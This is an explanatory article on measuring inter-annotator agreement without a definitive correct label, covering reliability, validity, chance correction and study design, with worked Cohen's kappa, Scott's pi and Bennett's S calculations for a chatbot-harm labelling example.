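# Measuring agreement between annotators when there is no definitive correct label

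## What agreement can show when no correct label is available

Researchers often have no correct answers to check people's labels against. To judge whether the labels can be trusted, they instead have several people label the same material separately and measure how often the labels match. Psychologists, statisticians and linguists have developed measures for this, under headings such as inter-annotator agreement and inter-rater reliability. The best known is Cohen's kappa.

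Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives harmful replies. It samples replies and asks several people to mark each one "harmful" or "not harmful". Each reply is called an item, and whoever assigns the labels, whether a person or an AI system, is an annotator. The annotators who label the same items form a panel. A reference label is one that researchers treat as correct so that they can score other labels against it. "Ground truth" and "gold label" usually mean the same thing. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out that a team that had the true answer for every item would not need annotators.

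*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of chatbot exchanges with safety labels, on which language models acting as annotators disagreed. One reply explains why some priests have abused children, citing the priests' psychological troubles and the lure of secrecy. A reader could see it as a serious psychological explanation or as close to an excuse. The models split almost evenly on another item, which BeaverTails labels simply "safe".

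### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

Researchers use the phrase "no ground truth" for at least three different predicaments, and the same agreement figure means something different in each.

Sometimes a correct label exists but nobody can observe it. For example, a patient either had a disease or did not, but if no later test settled the matter, only the opinions of the doctors who looked at the slides remain. Similarly, annotators may be unable to find out whether a particular user came to harm after reading the chatbot's reply. If two annotators disagree about this, one of them is wrong, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Statistical methods called latent class models can be used to estimate such hidden labels from the annotators' labels alone. People can also rule out some labels without knowing the correct one. In an example from Harvey and colleagues, anyone can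 reject the label "strawberry" for a photograph of a tree, even if they don't know the species.

It is not always clear whether a correct label is available. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) considers bone marrow samples, where expert readers disagree often enough to change the diagnosis for a non-trivial share of samples. A model that scores 94% against the majority reading has matched a professional standard 94% of the time. The paper concludes that correctness here is just coherence with such a standard, which the profession may later revise. That seems about right for whether a borderline cell counts as a plasma cell, but too strong for whether the patient is ill, which the course of the illness may eventually show.

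In other tasks the instructions determine what is correct. If the company's content policy bans any reply that gives a drug dose, then a reply with a dose in it counts as harmful in the study, whatever the annotator thinks. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) had annotators look for six types of error in AI-generated images, each a violation of guidelines that a particular community had defined. In such tasks, a disagreement means that an annotator made a mistake or that the guidelines leave the case open. Harvey and colleagues call these "error" and "ambiguity", and separate them because retraining annotators helps with error, while ambiguity calls for better instructions. In a study they cite, managers treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay many workers, though the tasks may well have been unclear.

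In 1996 the computational linguist Jean Carletta held in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* that "there are no real experts" in subjective labelling, so even the person who wrote the instructions is not the final authority on them. Comparing novices with an expert shows how well the written instructions convey what the expert thinks they convey, more than it shows how accurate the novices are.

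Some questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, have several defensible answers, so two careful people can follow the same instructions and still disagree. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, illustrate this with two annotators who each label short remarks twice. For "You're being ridiculous", one chooses "offensive" both times and the other "not offensive" both times, and each stands by the choice on review, because they have different thresholds. For "Oh, that's just perfect", both change their labels in the second round, because neither can settle on a reading without the context. For "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard", they share a standard, but one of them makes a mistake in the first round. A single round would have shown only that the annotators disagreed on all three remarks.

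In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's replies on mental health. Their reliability was poor on every factor and worst on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, where Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203 (zero means agreement no better than chance). They disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, and interviews showed that the disagreement came from different views of what an AI system should do for a patient at all. More training would probably not have removed this disagreement, and perhaps should not have. Some safety benchmark developers quoted in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) likewise think that difficulty reaching agreement reflects real pluralism about safety. Another developer in the study instead ran many training sessions with group discussion to bring the clinical experts into agreement.

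Most real tasks mix the three situations, as Chew and colleagues expect. The word "harmful" can belong to any of them, depending on whether the company means "hurt somebody", "broke our policy" or "a decent person would object". A company that has not decided which it means will have trouble interpreting its agreement figure, however carefully it calculates it.

### Reliability, validity and shared mistakes

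Reliability is the extent to which a labelling procedure gives the same result when other annotators repeat it. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call this reproducibility and distinguish it from stability, which is whether the same annotator gives the same labels on a later occasion. Researchers seldom check stability. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing that found 56 reporting it. Reproducibility matters because the company wants the harm rate to describe its chatbot. If another five annotators would have produced a very different rate, the rate largely reflects who the company hired.

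Validity is the extent to which the labels capture what they are meant to capture. The two are connected in one direction only. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a prerequisite for validity, for the reason that when annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the data. They compare it to witnesses who contradict one another and leave everybody else unsure what happened. Consistent witnesses, on the other hand, may share a prejudice and be wrong together. (The prerequisite fits hidden labels and policy labels best. Where several answers are defensible, two annotators can each give a valid label and still disagree.)

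Dialect is a documented case of prejudice affecting labels. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets, and that models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. When annotators were told a tweet's likely dialect, they were significantly less likely to mark it offensive. The words of the tweet were the same in both conditions, so part of the original label came from the annotator's unfamiliarity with the dialect. The review also describes later work in which annotators who more strongly endorsed racist statements in a questionnaire were more likely to mark African American English as toxic and to let anti-Black remarks pass.

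These findings are not agreement figures, but they imply that annotators with the same blind spot would agree about those tweets and get a very high kappa. Adding more annotators with that blind spot would not expose the problem. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that expert panels whose members are alike may agree closely and amplify the bias they share, while mixed panels give noisier labels and a wider range of views.

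The same thing happens with AI annotators, and it can be measured where an answer key exists. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On average, pairs matched about 60% of the time. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. Some of this agreement may come from wrong options that would tempt anybody. Without the answer key, the cause hardly matters, because two matching wrong answers look exactly like two matching right ones. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answers more often,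 so picking better models does not make their agreement more independent.

In practice, people still treat agreement as evidence of quality. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Most calculated agreement and tried to get it high. Several said that high agreement need not mean correct labels, but still felt they needed it for outsiders to accept their data.

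### Observed agreement and the problem of chance

The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. If they match on 70 of 100 replies, observed agreement is 0.7. With more than two annotators, one counts the pairs of annotators that agree. Every measure discussed so far starts from observed agreement or its complement, observed disagreement.

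Percent agreement on its own is hard to compare between studies because it depends partly on how many labels the annotators can choose from. Suppose two annotators ignore the replies and toss coins to label each one "harmful" or "not harmful". Two of the four equally likely combinations are matches, so they agree on about half the replies. If the company adds a third label, "borderline", and the annotators pick at random among all three, only three of the nine combinations are matches, and agreement falls to about 33%. Agreement of 55% is therefore barely better than chance with two labels, but with three it means that the annotators were at least responding to something in the replies.

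Percentage agreement also depends on how common each label is. Artstein and Poesio describe two annotators who each use one category 95% of the time. If they labelled items at random in those proportions, they would agree on 90.5% of them, nearly always because both picked the common category. An observed agreement of 90% would therefore be slightly worse than chance. Harmful replies are usually rare, so a high percentage agreement in the chatbot study may be little better than chance.

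Correcting for chance addresses both difficulties in the same way. A chance-corrected coefficient subtracts the agreement that annotators would reach by chance, called the expected agreement, from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The coefficient is 1 when the annotators match on everything, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Coefficients differ mainly in how they model chance.

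Even after the correction, agreement above chance is a low standard. Hayes and Krippendorff consider a test against chance irrelevant to whether data are trustworthy, because what matters is how far the annotators fall short of perfect agreement and whether the shortfall is tolerable for the intended use. The corrected figure also still depends on the choice of items. In Carletta's example of marking boundaries in speech, the result depends on whether one counts every clause, every word or every phoneme as a place where a boundary might fall. The chatbot company would face the same problem if it switched from labelling whole replies to labelling single sentences, most of which any reader would find harmless.

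### Where the measures came from

Agreement measures corrected for chance grew up in psychology and in content analysis, the systematic classification of newspaper articles, broadcasts and similar material. An early one, S (1954), assumed that chance would spread labels evenly over all the categories, so a researcher could raise the score by adding categories that nobody used. William Scott's *Reliability of Content Analysis* (1955) proposed the coefficient pi, which estimates chance agreement from how often the annotators used each category. In 1960 Jacob Cohen published kappa, which uses a separate chance distribution for each annotator. Many more measures followed, and Hayes and Krippendorff cite a 1988 comparison of 43 for unordered categories alone.

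Language researchers were late to adopt agreement measures that correct for chance. When Carletta surveyed work on discourse and dialogue, four groups were defending their labels with four unrelated measures, none of which did so. One group scored its annotators against the majority opinion of the same annotators, a method that guarantees at least 50% agreement when there are two categories. Carletta proposed that the field borrow kappa from content analysis, and Artstein and Poesio report that it quickly became the standard. They also note a confusion over the name, since the statistic Carletta recommended as kappa descends from Scott's pi, not from Cohen's coefficient.

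Researchers now use the same statistics to check language models. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) used Cohen's kappa to compare a model's labels for child welfare records with those of expert reviewers. Others apply it to AI judges, which are language models that label or score the output of AI systems. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that AI judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven sets of graded ratings. On learner essays, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judge and human label. The judges may share errors, but the paper notes that noisy human labels, or a shared tendency to mark lower than people do, could produce the same pattern. Many of the items that AI judges score also have more than one acceptable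 rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that allowing for this changed which judge was chosen, and that the judge picked by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the new choice.

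## Setting up the double-labelling study

Before the chatbot company calculates any coefficient, it has to decide what to ask its annotators, who they will be, how they will work, and which replies more than one of them will label. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to repair later. For example, when two annotators agree, the company can't calculate from their labels whether they read the reply the same way or had discussed it with each other.

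### One reading or many

The company might want annotators to apply a content policy even if they disagree with it, or it might want to know how users would react to the chatbot's replies. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call instructions prescriptive when they set one reading for everybody, and descriptive when they ask for each annotator's own view. They don't think either is better in general. A team training a model to enforce a platform's rules needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech vary needs descriptive ones. If a team doesn't choose, its labels will neither apply one policy consistently nor record opinion in a usable way.

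The choice between prescriptive and descriptive instructions changes what low agreement means. Prescriptive instructions determine what is correct, so low agreement signals annotator error or unclear rules. Under descriptive instructions, low agreement may itself be a valid result. Röttger and colleagues say that an agreement coefficient can then at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well the annotators did, because the data don't distinguish a sincere difference of opinion from a careless click.

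Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected coefficient for more than two annotators.

| Question put to the group | Guidance | Observed agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
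| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators who were asked about "criteria" and given a short definition agreed no more than those asked for their personal feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. People given a short definition seem to fall back on their own views. A company that asks for "harmful replies, as defined by our policy" but supplies only two sentences of policy has probably run a descriptive study without meaning to.

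But as James notes, oversimplified guidelines can also produce high agreement, so high agreement does not show that the guidelines are good. If the company told annotators to mark a reply harmful whenever it contained a swear word, kappa would be close to 1, but the labels would be useless.

Each approach has drawbacks. Prescriptive instructions require someone to decide whose view to write down, which can exclude minority views, though outsiders can read the rules and object to them. The rules also never cover everything. A whistleblower revealed that Facebook's moderators were using 300 pages of them in 2021, and even those had gaps. Descriptive studies, like surveys, require the company to specify whose opinions it wants and then recruit enough of those people for each item. Röttger and colleagues put that number at dozens if not hundreds. One study they cite collected toxicity labels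 from 641 annotators, but for only 15 examples. The company would learn very little about its users from three annotators' personal views.

A team may not know at first which approach suits its task. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) proposes looking at where the disagreement comes from. If the criteria are too loose, the team can tighten the definitions and add tie-breaking rules. If the items really show several things at once, it can let annotators give more than one label or record several perspectives. For the chatbot company, a small pilot would be the cheapest way to find out which applies.

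### Instructions and annotators

Whichever approach the company takes, it wants to know whether other people would produce similar labels. Klaus Krippendorff, who worked out the standard requirements for testing this in content analysis, asks for complete written instructions, fixed in advance, and at least three annotators who work independently and whom the researchers choose by stated criteria. Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015) explain in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis* that reliability has to come from the written instructions because anyone who repeats the study will use different people.

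Teams often add rules as awkward cases turn up, which Artstein and Poesio list as a breach of the first requirement. Suppose that after 400 replies the chatbot team decides that medical advice with a disclaimer is not harmful. The earlier and later labels follow different rules, so nobody could reproduce the whole set from the final instructions. Krippendorff, in *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, a guide for users of a text-labelling program, tells researchers to ignore any new labels that annotators invent, except as suggestions for the next round's instructions.

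Writing good instructions requires watching people use them, so they have to be revised before the real items are labelled. Lacy and colleagues recommend that annotators practise on similar material from outside the study until they are reliable, and only then start on the real items. If agreement on the real items is still too low, they recommend using new annotators for the second attempt, because the old ones have already labelled those items. They also point out that much training happens in conversation, and that what annotators decide there may never be added to the written instructions.

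If a study states its criteria for choosing annotators, another team can recruit similar people. Hayes and Krippendorff ask for annotators "common enough to be found elsewhere". Long-term collaborators are a poor choice because they may agree simply because they know what the research is for, whatever the instructions say. The company would have this problem if the people who wrote its content policy also labelled the replies.

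Lacy and colleagues want at least one annotator who did not write the instructions, so that the team can check whether the author applies them differently from everybody else. *LINEAGE* (2026), a benchmark that traces how AI papers build on earlier ones, allows this comparison because two annotators and one of the authors separately labelled the same 50 papers. On an overlap score where 1 means identical answers, the two annotators reached 0.976 with each other, and 0.971 and 0.981 with the author. The author therefore doesn't seem to have interpreted the task differently from the annotators.

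Artstein and Poesio think Krippendorff's approach is too strict about experts, since some judgments are beyond most people. Ordinary annotators often can't make the fine distinctions between word meanings that dictionaries draw, for example, while professional lexicographers, with arbitration, have reached about 95.5% agreement. Where only experts can do the work, Artstein and Poesio would still measure agreement, on the understanding that the result applies to other annotators from the same population. This seems reasonable, provided the team states that limit. If clinicians label the chatbot's replies about medication, their kappa doesn't show how well crowd workers would agree.

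A third annotator makes it less likely that everyone shares the same odd reading of the instructions, and helps to locate problems. When two annotators match on only 70% of replies, the team can't tell which one is causing the disagreement. If annotators A and B match on 90%, and each matches C on 70%, the team should talk to C, though C may be the one who read the instructions correctly.

### Working alone

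Annotators lose their independence when they discuss items and settle on a majority answer, or when they consult one another about cases the instructions don't cover. Lacy and colleagues note that some members of a group have more influence than others, so a group's labels may depend more on who argues best than on the instructions. Discussion may well improve the labels, but they then can't show how each person would have labelled the items working alone from the instructions.

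Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026), in *DyMT-ESB*, a study of social bias in long chatbot conversations, measured agreement before and after annotators saw an AI judge's labels. The judge marked replies as biased or not, and three of the paper's authors labelled 125 conversation turns from 25 dialogues to check it. Working alone, the annotators had an observed agreement of 74% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.35. Each annotator then went back to the items where their label differed from the judge's, read the judge's label and stated reasons, and decided whether that label was acceptable. Fleiss' kappa rose to 0.68, and Cohen's kappa between the annotators' majority label and the judge rose from 0.31 to 0.91.

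Part of this rise comes from the procedure. Annotators didn't review items where they already agreed with the judge, so every change they made brought them closer to the judge, and usually to the other annotators as well. The question had also become easier, because someone who would have called a borderline reply biased may still find "not biased" acceptable.

Hida and colleagues warn against treating the second set of figures as an independent measure of agreement, and their main results use only the first-phase labels. The second phase does suggest that the annotators could accept either label for many of the disputed replies. But anyone who saw only the 0.68 would think the annotators had agreed far more than they did. Even 0.35 may make the guidelines look better than they are, since the annotators helped write the paper and probably understood its definition of bias better than newcomers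 would.

The chatbot company could make the same mistake and be less likely to notice it. If its labelling software showed an AI judge's suggestion beside each reply from the start, the annotators would tend to follow it, and the company would have no earlier figure for comparison.

Teams often need a single final label for each item, and they can settle disputes after calculating agreement on the original labels. *LINEAGE* does this, leaving the adjudicated labels out of its agreement figure. To settle disputes, Lacy and colleagues prefer choosing at random among the labels given, because discussion or a ruling by whoever wrote the instructions can bias the results. Random choice makes sense for borderline replies, but it's a strange way to settle a case where one annotator plainly overlooked a line of the policy.

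### Choosing the items

Hayes and Krippendorff want the items in a reliability test to be a random sample, or close to one, of the material in question. Krippendorff also wants the sample to include every category often enough to yield at least five agreements by chance. These requirements conflict when a category is rare. If each of two annotators marks 10% of replies harmful, by chance they will both mark the same reply harmful 1% of the time, so the company needs 500 replies to expect five such matches. It needs 2,000 if each annotator marks 5% harmful.

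Krippendorff's suggestion for rare categories is stratified sampling, which means deliberately drawing enough items from each category. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) did something similar. Three experts labelled 24 papers, two for each of six methods of estimating causal effects and twelve that used none of them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 overall, and ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 for the individual methods. With two papers per method, the separate figures are very rough, and the even split between papers with and without such methods need not match the literature. (Enriching a sample with rare items also changes the coefficient itself, which matters a good deal for harmful replies.)

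The sample should also cover the different kinds of material. Artstein and Poesio argue that every domain has its own complications, so instructions that work on the chatbot's cooking advice may fail on its replies about self-harm.

### Labelling only some items twice

Labelling everything several times is expensive, so many teams give a shared block of items to several annotators and the rest to one annotator each. They calculate agreement on the shared block and assume it holds for the whole set. In *Leveraging Contrastive Learning for a Similarity-Guided Tampered Document Data Generation Pipeline* (2026), five annotators each judged 600 cases of their own and 100 that all five shared. This took 3,500 judgments for 3,100 cases, instead of the 15,500 needed for all five to label every case.

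This only works if the shared items resemble the others. If the company uses the first 100 replies, or the ones that looked interesting, the agreement figure may not hold for the rest. Annotators also have to work the same way on both parts, but they may take more care over an item if they know a colleague will check it. *Investigating the Impact of AI-Supported Self-Coaching as a Professional Development Model*, a study of teachers in early childhood classrooms, guarded against both problems. The researchers picked at least 30% of the sessions at random for a second observer to record independently, and did not tell the main observer which ones they were.

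Annotators can also change over time. In *Good role models?*, a video study of how well parents brush their teeth, all the observers passed a demanding calibration test before they began. When a colleague later labelled ten randomly chosen videos again, it became clear that the observer responsible for brushing movements had drifted. A shared block that everybody completes in the first week would miss this, so the company should scatter the shared replies through the whole labelling period. (Giving annotators some of their own earlier items again is another way to catch drift.)

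The agreement figure also has to apply to the annotators who labelled the rest of the data. For *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025), three annotators labelled 60 of 200 technical-support conversations, and one annotator labelled each of the remaining 140. Two of the three agreed more closely with each other, and 80% of the final dataset's labels are theirs. The other 40 conversations have only the third annotator's labels, so the best pair's agreement would overstate the reliability of those labels. Agreement between single annotators is also little direct evidence of how reliable majority labels are. If the company uses majority votes for the shared replies and single labels elsewhere, its dataset will contain labels of two qualities.

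### What to store

The company should keep every individual label, with a code for the annotator who gave it. If it keeps only the majority label, nobody can tell whether the vote was five to nothing or three to two, calculate a different coefficient, or notice that one annotator accounts for most of the disagreements. If annotators review items later, the company should keep both the original and revised labels. Hida and colleagues could report both 0.35 and 0.68 because they kept the two phases separate. The version of the instructions and the date of each label are also worth recording, since they help explain a sudden change.

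James recommends documenting annotators' backgrounds, training and recruitment, which affect how far an agreement figure applies to other people. The relevant background depends on the task, such as clinical experience for replies about medication, or dialect and country for offensive language. But more detail will not necessarily explain the disagreements. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), researchers who used demographic information to model annotators' labels have had mixed results. Personal details also create a privacy risk, which the company can reduce by storing them under codes, separately from names.

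## Calculating agreement between two annotators

Two annotators and two labels make the simplest case, and the chatbot company can calculate it by hand. Suppose annotators A and B each label the same 100 replies, working alone. They both mark 20 replies harmful and both mark 50 not harmful. A alone marks 10 harmful, and B alone marks 20. (Artstein and Poesio use the same counts for two people sorting remarks into statements and requests for information.)

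| | B: harmful | B: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: harmful** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **A: not harmful** | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Observed agreement is (20 + 50) / 100, or 0.70. The totals show that A marked 30% of the replies harmful and B marked 40%.

### The shared formula

Three well-known coefficients, Bennett's S, Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa, correct observed agreement for chance with the same formula:

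coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If chance alone would produce 54 matches in 100 replies, the annotators can exceed chance by at most 46 matches. A and B matched on 70 replies, which is 16 more than chance would produce, and 16/46 is about 0.35. The result is lower than observed agreement unless the annotators match on every reply, because chance always accounts for some of the matches.

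Expected agreement is the probability that the two annotators would give the same label if each drew labels at random, without looking at the reply or at the other's label. The probability that both draw "harmful" is the probability that A draws it multiplied by the probability that B draws it. The probability that both draw "not harmful" is calculated the same way, and the sum of the two is expected agreement. The three coefficients differ only in the probabilities they use for each annotator's draws.

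| Coefficient | Probability of drawing "harmful" | Expected agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett's S | 0.50 for both | 0.50² + 0.50² = 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Scott's pi | 0.35 for both | 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 | 0.155 / 0.455 = 0.341 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.30 for A, 0.40 for B | 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.54 | 0.16 / 0.46 = 0.348 |

### Three models of chance

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S gives every label the same probability, so unused labels raise it. If the company added a "borderline" button that A and B never pressed, S would rise from 0.40 to 0.55. With ten labels, eight of them unused, S would be 0.67. Pi and kappa would not change in either case. Supporters of S argue that equal probabilities are the best assumption when researchers do not know in advance how common each label is. Artstein and Poesio answer that researchers can estimate this from the labels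 afterwards.

Scott's pi estimates chance agreement by pooling the two annotators' labels. A and B used "harmful" 70 times in 200 labels, so pi gives each of them a 0.35 probability of choosing it by chance. This assumes that anyone labelling at random would follow the real mix of harmful and harmless replies, and that the pooled labels are the best available estimate of that mix. Cohen's kappa uses separate probabilities for each annotator, so its estimate of chance agreement also reflects their personal leanings.

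For the same table of labels, pi is never higher than S or kappa. It equals S when the pooled labels are spread evenly over the categories, and it equals kappa when one annotator uses each label as often as the other does.

### What zero and negative values mean

A kappa of zero means the annotators agree no more often than expected by chance, which can still be often. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes two observers who agree 68% of the time even though their ratings are statistically independent.

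If two annotators never agree, kappa or pi is minus expected agreement divided by (1 − expected agreement), the lowest possible value for that expected agreement. This is −1 when expected agreement is 0.5, but it can be much closer to zero when expected agreement is lower. Suppose A marks 10 of 100 replies harmful and B marks only the other 90 harmful. They disagree about every reply, but kappa is only −0.22, because annotators who mark replies harmful at such different rates would match by chance on just 18. Pi is −1, because it pools their labels, which makes expected agreement 0.5.

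A clearly negative value often points to a mix-up. If B had misread the buttons and swapped the two labels on every item, observed agreement in the example would be 0.30 and kappa would be −0.30. A value slightly below zero may only be noise, especially with few items. If both annotators mark every reply "not harmful", pi and kappa are undefined, because expected agreement is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

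### Annotators who use the labels at different rates

Pi and kappa differ by only 0.007 in the example because A and B use "harmful" at similar rates. When one annotator uses a label more than another, statisticians call the difference annotator bias. The term does not imply prejudice, since B may just have a lower threshold for harm than A. But the difference matters to the company, because A's labels suggest that 30% of the chatbot's replies are harmful and B's suggest 40%.

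In 1990 the medical researchers Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. One is that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. The other concerns annotator bias. *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* (Hertzberg, Xu and Haber, 2006) illustrates the second paradox with two tables, shown here with the chatbot's labels. In each table, the two annotators agree on 60 of 100 replies.

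| | Like-minded pair | Mismatched pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both "harmful" | 45 | 25 |
| Only A "harmful" | 15 | 35 |
| Only B "harmful" | 25 | 5 |
| Neither | 15 | 35 |
| Marked harmful by A / by B | 60 / 70 | 60 / 30 |
| Expected agreement (kappa) | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Scott's pi | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The pair of annotators who differ more in how often they say "harmful" has twice the kappa. Annotators with opposite leanings match less often by chance, so the same 60 matches exceed chance agreement by more.

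Annotator bias is only part of the reason, since pi also rises, from 0.12 to 0.19. The pooled share of "harmful" labels is 65% for the like-minded pair and 45% for the mismatched pair, and the more even split lowers expected agreement under pi as well. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, isolate the effect of bias with two tables that have the same pooled frequencies and the same 65% agreement. In one, the annotators use a label 55 and 60 times, and in the other 75 and 40 times. Pi is 0.28 for both tables, but kappa rises from 0.29 to 0.36. (The paper prints 0.27 and 0.418 for kappa, which do not follow from the counts in its own tables.)

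An extreme example from Hertzberg and colleagues shows how much kappa and pi can differ. One annotator says "yes" to 90 of 100 items and the other to 10, and their labels are otherwise unrelated. They match on 18 items. Kappa is 0, because 18 matches is what chance would produce given how often each annotator says "yes". Pi is −0.64, because two random draws from their pooled labels would match half the time.

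### Choosing between pi and kappa

Di Eugenio and Glass call kappa's behaviour the bias problem, but they still prefer kappa for most work on labelling dialogue. Annotators of dialogue nearly always differ in how often they use each label, so Di Eugenio and Glass think a model that gives them all the same frequencies seems unrealistic. Pooling the annotators' labels, as pi does, also hides who chose which label. In one of their examples, two annotators disagree on 25 of 150 uses of the word "okay". Pi is 0.663 whether the same person chose "accept" all 25 times or the disagreements split 15 to 10. Kappa is 0.672 in the one-sided case, and a one-sided pattern is useful to know about because a team may be able to remove it by rewriting the instructions. They recommend reporting kappa, pi and a third figure, twice the observed agreement minus one, which equals S when there are two labels.

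In *Evaluating Discourse and Dialogue Coding Schemes*, Craggs and McGee Wood argue instead that kappa is unsuitable when annotators' leanings differ, because it depends on the leanings of the particular people who took part. The purpose of a reliability study is to predict how the instructions will work for other people, so its annotators should be interchangeable. They would recruit more annotators so that no individual has much influence on the result. They add that kappa isn't needed to detect annotator bias, since the totals in the table already show it. They also think that reporting three coefficients for one property suggests a lack of confidence in all of them.

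Their objection is persuasive for the chatbot company, which wants to know whether its instructions would produce similar labels if other annotators used them. But that doesn't mean annotators can raise kappa just by disagreeing. Artstein and Poesio point out that observed and expected agreement come from the same labels, so annotators can't change one without affecting the other. For example, if A in the mismatched pair marks 60 replies harmful and B marks 30, they can match on at most 70 replies, and kappa can't exceed 0.44. The like-minded pair could match on 90 and reach 0.78.

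Artstein and Poesio also argue that pi works even when annotators use the labels at different rates, contrary to a common belief. Expected agreement under pi is the chance that two arbitrary annotators would match, while under kappa it is the chance that the two people who did the labelling would match. They think researchers should decide which of these they want to know, regardless of how much the annotators differ.

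To show when kappa is useful, they imagine an investor who consults two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to say "buy" and a pessimist who tends to say "sell". These two will agree less often than two like-minded analysts would, so their recommendations are less reproducible, which is what pi measures. But if both say "buy", the investor has more reason to believe them than if two optimists had said it. On this view, pi is suited to measuring reproducibility, while kappa is relevant to how far to trust the items on which the annotators agree.

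This defence of kappa works better for single items than for the whole set. If B calls replies harmful freely and A rarely does, then when both call a reply harmful, most of the evidence comes from A's label. One kappa for all 100 replies doesn't identify which matches are of that kind. For its main purpose the company would do better to report pi, along with the 30% and 40% rates so that readers can see the difference.

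In practice, choosing between kappa and pi seldom changes the result much. The gap between them depends on annotator bias, which Artstein and Poesio define as pi's expected agreement minus kappa's. For two annotators and two labels, the bias is half the squared difference between the rates at which they use a given label. A and B's rates differ by 10 percentage points, so their bias is 0.005. A difference of 40 points would make it 0.08. The gap also shrinks as observed agreement rises, and it disappears when agreement is perfect.

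Hertzberg and colleagues give figures for two pathologists who classified 118 cases of possible carcinoma. One put 52 cases in the lower two of five classes and the other put 39 there, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. Even so, kappa and pi are nearly equal, at 0.664 and 0.660. Artstein and Poesio had to experiment at length to invent a table in which the two coefficients fell on either side of 0.80, a common threshold for good reliability, and even then the values were 0.7995 and 0.8013. The difference between the coefficients also tends to shrink as the number of annotators grows.

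A small gap between pi and kappa can still matter to a team that treats a threshold as a rule. In the "okay" example, pi is 0.663 and kappa is 0.672, on either side of the 0.67 cut-off that many language researchers use. The problem there is the cut-off, because the two values indicate practically the same level of agreement.

### Chance as guessing on every item

S, pi and kappa all calculate chance agreement as if the annotators labelled every item at random, although nobody thinks A and B did this. Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, objects that expected agreement makes sense only if everyone decides at random, in which case kappa would be zero. Once kappa is clearly above zero, that assumption must be false, and it is unclear what the size of kappa measures. Uebersax accepts that kappa can show whether agreement is better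 than chance but, like Hayes and Krippendorff, thinks researchers need to know more than that.

Hertzberg and colleagues make the related objection that we should not expect two annotators' labels to be independent, even if the annotators never speak to each other, because both are responding to the same reply.

One reply is that random labelling only marks the bottom of a scale. Craggs and McGee Wood place a study's agreement between the best case, in which annotators match perfectly, and the worst, in which they can't apply the categories and label at random. The scale is useful even if nobody guessed, but it only shows how far agreement is from each end, not the share of labels that are sound.

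A different approach assumes that annotators guess on some items only. Moss (2023), in *Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and Knowledge Coefficients*, brings together several models of this kind. The idea is easiest to see in psychiatry, where some patients are textbook cases that any competent doctor can classify, and disagreement arises mostly over the others. Suppose A and B both recognise the correct label for a share x of the replies. On the rest they guess, and match as often as expected agreement predicts. Then:

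observed agreement = x + (1 − x) × expected agreement

Solving this equation for x gives the chance-correction formula. With kappa's expected agreement of 0.54, x is 0.348. A and B would have known the answer for about 35 replies and guessed on about 65. They would have matched on about 35 of the guesses, which makes 70 matches in total.

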